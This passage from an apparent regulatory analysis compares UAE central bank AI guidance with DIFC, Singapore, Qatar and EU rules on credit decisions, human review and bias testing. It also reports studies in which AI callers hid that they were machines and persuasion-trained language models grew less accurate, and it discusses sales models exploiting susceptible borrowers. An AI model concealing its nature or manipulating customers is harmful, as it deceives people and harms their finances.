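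The customer could also argue that the bank's silence was misleading under clause 2.3.2.2 of the Consumer Protection Regulation, which covers omissions that are likely to deceive. Using a human name for the AI strengthens this argument. The bank could reply that the customer had accepted AI calls and that the omission concerned the caller rather than the card.

Firms have a strong commercial reason not to tell customers they are talking to an AI. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong, Fang and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment with more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. An AI caller that didn't identify itself sold as much as proficient salespeople and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it identified itself at the start, purchases fell by almost 80%. The study predates today's language models, and customers may now be more used to AI, so the effect could be smaller.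 But the result suggests that many customers care whether they are talking to a person, which supports treating non-disclosure as a material omission.

### Where does tailoring become manipulation?

Financial advice must be tailored to the customer to be suitable, but tailoring can also make a sales pitch more persuasive. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro, Gallotti and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate social and political questions with either a person or GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. Some opponents received basic details about the participant, such as age, education and employment. GPT-4 had no statistically clear advantage over human opponents without these details, but with them it was more persuasive in 64.4% of the comparisons where the two differed in persuasiveness.

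A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 language models on almost 77,000 people. Training models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Personalisation had a smaller effect than either. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

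Both studies concern political opinions, and people may be harder to persuade when their own money is at stake. Even so, the studies suggest that a bank can't prevent manipulation just by withholding personal data from its sales model. The model needs a customer's age, income and employment to judge which products are suitable, and it could mislead customers without using that information. A bank that trains a chatbot to sell more should also check whether its answers have become less accurate.

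A more useful test is what happens to customers after the sale. A bank could randomly assign 10,000 customers to receive tailored loan offers and another 10,000 to receive a standard one. The results below are invented:

| | Tailored offers | Standard offer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took a loan | 600 | 400 | +200 |
| Missed a payment within six months | 90 | 20 | +70 |

Tailoring the offer brought in 200 more loans but also 70 more borrowers who missed a payment, or 35 for every 100 extra loans. With the standard offer, 5 in 100 borrowers missed one. This would be a good reason to suspect that the model is finding people who are easy to persuade rather than people who need a loan, though it wouldn't prove manipulation.

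Missed payments take months to appear. Where customers have a cooling-off period, normally five business days, a rise in cancellations during it would be an earlier warning. Customers can waive the period in writing, so the bank should also check that its chatbot isn't encouraging them to.

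## How does the guidance compare with rules in other financial centres?

A borrower who is refused a loan can demand more from the lender in the DIFC or the European Union than in the mainland UAE, because binding data protection law in both places covers automated decisions. The CBUAE's Guidance Note is closer to the guidelines of the central banks of Singapore and Qatar, which also focus on how firms govern and test AI. The note has less legal force than the DIFC and EU rules, but it is more specific than either about boards and how often to test for bias.

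| | Legal force | What it covers | Human review | Testing | Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mainland UAE:** Guidance Note | Non-binding | AI that may affect consumers, especially high-impact decisions | Customers should be able to request it | Bias tests once a year "or" after material changes | Should be accountable for AI and its outcomes |
| **DIFC:** Data Protection Law and Regulation 10 | Binding | AI that processes personal data, in any industry | Right to object to solely automated decisions, with exceptions | Assessment of bias risk; audits if the Commissioner requires them | No specific duty |
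| **Singapore:** AI risk guidelines | Non-binding; apply from October 2027 | All AI at all financial institutions | Human oversight in proportion to risk | Testing and monitoring in proportion to risk | Should oversee AI risk |
| **Qatar:** central bank's AI guideline | Supervisory guideline | AI at licensed firms | Human oversight | Bias tests | Accountable for AI |
| **EU:** GDPR and AI Act | Binding; delay proposed for the AI Act's high-risk duties | Solely automated decisions with serious effects; credit scoring; life and health insurance pricing | Right to human intervention | Checks on accuracy and biased data | No specific duty on a lender's board |

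Financial supervisors wrote the three texts that address boards. The DIFC text is a data protection law and the EU text is a product-safety law, and both apply to employers and hospitals as well as banks. Other financial rules already make boards in the DIFC and the EU responsible for risk in general.

### The UAE's financial free zones

The DIFC's Regulation 10, which supplements the zone's Data Protection Law, took effect in September 2023 (Mayer Brown, *AI Regulation in the DIFC*, 2026). Firms had until January 2026 to comply, according to Noqta (2026), a technology site. The regulation covers any "machine-based system" that operates at least partly autonomously and processes personal data to generate an output (text reproduced in AGORA, *DIFC Data Protection Regulations, Regulation 10*, 2023). That includes most loan-scoring models, even for small loans, because the regulation has no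 threshold like "high-impact decision".

The DIFC regulation calls the firm that benefits from a system its "Deployer", even if a supplier runs it. It treats the Deployer as the controller, the party with the main duties under data protection law. A DIFC lender that rents a scoring tool therefore has binding duties for that tool, while the Guidance Note only recommends that firms take responsibility for outsourced AI.

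When a customer first uses an app or website that relies on such a system, the firm must give a notice explaining in plain terms what the system does with personal data, what it produces and how the firm uses the result. The notice must also name the codes or principles behind the system's design. The binding DIFC regulation lists several examples, including the non-binding 2021 guidelines on enabling technologies from the CBUAE and its fellow regulators. The list predates the 2026 Guidance Note and doesn't include it, but the DIFC's Commissioner of Data Protection can add new entries.

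Anyone affected can also request evidence of how the system triggers human intervention when it might treat someone unfairly, and the firm's assessment of the risk of unjust bias. The firm may redact trade secrets, but the Commissioner can demand the full version. The Guidance Note appears to contain no comparable right. Under it, lenders should test for bias, but customers have no way to see the results.

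The strictest part of Regulation 10 applies to some high-risk processing, which under the Data Protection Law includes processing that uses new technologies that materially increase the risk to people's rights. A firm may use AI for this only if the Commissioner has set audit and certification requirements and the system meets them. Read literally, this bans such systems until the Commissioner has published the requirements. The firm must also appoint an Autonomous Systems Officer, a role similar to a data protection officer's. These rules might cover a language model that reads loan applicants' bank statements, but probably not a conventional scorecard that a lender has used for ten years.

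The DIFC proposed changes in June 2026. According to Hadef & Partners' *AI and data privacy* (2026), the officer would need more technical expertise, and firms that don't need an officer would still have to make someone responsible for compliance. A new Regulation 11 would let the Commissioner recognise outside certification schemes. The consultation closed on 18 July, and no final version had been found by early December.

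The zones' financial regulators, the DFSA and the FSRA, have issued less on AI. They helped write the 2021 guidelines, but neither appears to have published a separate AI rulebook since, so their general rules on conduct and risk apply. Regulation 10 does not apply in the ADGM, but the ADGM's own 2021 data protection regulations include a right, modelled on EU law, concerning automated decisions.

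### Singapore and Qatar

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed its guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025 and issued them on 7 October 2026. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that the guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI.

MAS is clearer than the CBUAE about the force of its guidelines. Under its general policy, a firm that departs from a guideline commits no offence and faces no civil penalty, but MAS may consider the departure when it assesses the firm's risk. The CBUAE has published no such statement about the Guidance Note, and the word "guidelines" in the UAE's sanctions article leaves some doubt about the Note's force. Commentators have overstated the force of Singapore's text too. Linklaters' *MAS Consults on New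 AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions* describes the proposal as containing detailed controls that firms "must adopt".

The MAS guidelines address any risk that AI creates for a financial institution, whereas the CBUAE's focus on consumers. A model that misprices bonds for a bank's own trading desk is clearly covered by Singapore's guidelines but only marginally by the UAE's. Singapore's closest equivalent to Section 7(c) is in the non-binding MAS principles of 2018 on fairness and ethics in AI, which include channels for customers to request a review of decisions made with AI.

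Singapore's proposal covers fairness, explainability, human oversight, testing, monitoring and suppliers. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, firms should apply each control where it is relevant and in proportion to the risk. A firm must therefore decide for itself how often to test a model, whereas the Guidance Note gives a yearly interval.

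Firms in Singapore have far more time to prepare than firms in the UAE, where the CBUAE gave no transition period. MAS first proposed a 12-month transition, but under the final version, firms should meet the expectations on oversight and risk management from 7 October 2027 and those on controls and capabilities by 7 October 2028. In March 2026, before the text was final, MAS also published a handbook with case studies to help firms, which 24 banks, insurers and other firms had helped to develop, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The CBUAE encouraged firms to publish their own case studies.

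In the Gulf, Qatar has a fuller central-bank text on AI than Saudi Arabia. According to Noqta, Saudi Arabia has no law specifically on AI and relies on its data protection law. Qatar Central Bank issued an AI guideline in September 2024, and firms there need its approval before launching a high-risk system. The UAE's Guidance Note, by contrast, does not require approval to use AI, although outsourcing rules sometimes do.

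Modulos, which sells software for AI governance, finds that the two Gulf central banks agree on AI inventories, board accountability, human oversight and bias tests. A bank licensed in both countries could probably keep one inventory for both supervisors. Modulos also sees a regional consensus forming and expects other Gulf central banks to follow, but two central banks out of six are thin evidence for this, and the company would benefit from such a consensus.

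### Credit scores in the European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's preamble gives the "automatic refusal of an online credit application" as an example. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

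In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed a loophole that the word "solely" seemed to give lenders, who could have an employee approve whatever the score suggested. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA gave only a general outline, treating the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it made no decisions, because the bank had refused the loan.

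The court disagreed, holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise nobody would be answerable to the applicant, because the bureau could say it had decided nothing and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. The judgment did not specify how strongly a lender must rely on the score, although in the German case a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

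The Guidance Note avoids this problem because its phrase "using AI" also covers refusals that an officer signs. In this respect, it covers more loan decisions than Article 22 does.

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that sets duties according to risk, classes AI as high-risk when it is used to assess people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. It exempts AI that detects financial fraud. It does not list motor insurance, so a tool that rejects car repair claims makes high-impact decisions under the Guidance Note but is not high-risk under this part of the AI Act.

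Developers of high-risk systems must check their data for bias, test accuracy and design the systems so that people can oversee them. A lender that uses such a system must assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and assess its effects on people's fundamental rights before first use. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

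These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. What the Act requires of lenders in late 2026 depends on whether and in what form that delay became law, so lenders need to check the current text. The GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment apply in either case.

### One refused loan in three places

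Suppose an app refuses someone a personal loan within seconds, and no employee looks at the application.

In the mainland UAE, the applicant can demand the reason for the refusal and, after complaining, a written answer. They can ask for a person to reassess the application, but the bank has no clear legal duty to agree.

In the DIFC, the applicant can object to the decision because it was solely automated. The lender would probably reply that one of the exceptions applies. Baker McKenzie lists three, which closely match those in the GDPR. If the lender relied on the contract exception, the applicant could argue that automation was convenient rather than necessary, because a loan officer could have made the same decision.

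If the objection failed, the applicant could still use Regulation 10 to request the lender's assessment of bias risk and to submit a complaint challenging the outcome. The right to complain has no exception for consent or contracts, but the regulation does not guarantee that a successful complaint leads to a new credit decision. Relatively few DIFC firms lend to ordinary consumers, so such cases may be rare.

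The EU gives loan applicants the strongest rights. Under the GDPR, they can obtain human intervention even if they agreed to the automated decision. They can also demand an explanation of how the lender used their data to reach the result, as the Court of Justice confirmed in 2025 in a case about the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet. If the lender relied heavily on a credit bureau's score, the bureau has duties as well.

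The EU's newer law, the revised Consumer Credit Directive, is an even closer fit. Member states were due to apply it from 20 November 2026. It lets a borrower request a human review whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness "involves" automated processing, without having to show that the decision was solely automated. That wording is about as broad as the Guidance Note's "using AI", but the lender has to comply.

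The applicant cannot demand the loan itself in any of the three places. A reviewer who looks at the file properly may still refuse the loan.

### Guidance or binding rules?

Supporters of guidance argue that it can keep up with the technology and suit firms of different sizes. Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director of MAS, said its "proportionate, risk-based guidelines" would enable responsible innovation, according to FinTech Global's *MAS pushes responsible AI use in finance* (2025). The MAS chairman, Gan Kim Yong, also argued for principles that firms can apply proportionately as AI evolves, Fintech News Singapore reported.

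Tan reports that respondents to Singapore's consultation expressed "strong support" for this approach. One respondent, the Asian financial industry association ASIFMA (2026), strongly supported MAS's aims. But regulated firms have an interest in avoiding duties that customers can enforce, so their support is good evidence that guidance suits firms but weak evidence that it protects borrowers.

The AI Act is better evidence for the supporters. In 2024, EU lawmakers set the date when its rules for high-risk systems would take effect. When the technical standards that firms needed were not ready, the Commission had to propose another law to change that date. MAS, by contrast, doubled the preparation time for part of its guidelines on its own authority, and it plans to consult in 2027 on further guidance for AI agents.

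The speed of regulation seems to depend at least as much on who makes the rules as on whether they are binding. One authority can amend its own regulations much faster than the EU's 27 member states and parliament can agree on a law. The DIFC consulted for only 30 days on changes to its binding Regulation 10, and its chief legal officer, Jacques Visser, said the framework must be "able to respond to the way these technologies are being used", according to Gulf News' *Proposed changes focus on AI systems, certification and data governance*. Singapore's guidance is slower, with almost three years between the proposal and the date by which firms should meet all of it.

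The best argument for binding rules is that customers can enforce them, as in the SCHUFA case. The regional data protection authority had rejected the applicant's complaint, but the applicant could go to court because the right was set out in law. The result changed the duties of credit bureaus across the EU. A borrower refused a loan by a bank that ignores the Guidance Note can complain about the refusal, but cannot go to court to enforce the note itself. The CBUAE decides whether the bank has to change its practice.

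Binding rules do not necessarily tell firms exactly what to do. Regulation 10 requires systems to be fair and unbiased without defining a test, and the meaning of "draws strongly" is open to dispute. In mid-2025, nearly two years after Regulation 10 took effect, most DIFC firms in the DFSA's survey still wanted to know how existing rules applied to AI. The DFSA is their financial regulator, so their answers reflect more than Regulation 10, but binding law had clearly not resolved their uncertainty.

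The CBUAE could make some provisions binding and keep others as guidance. Good methods for testing a language model may change within a year, so a detailed binding rule could soon be out of date. A refused borrower needs someone to look at the file again almost regardless of the type of model used. The CBUAE could therefore leave testing to guidance and amend its Consumer Protection Standards, which already bind every bank it licenses, to require banks to reassess refused applications.
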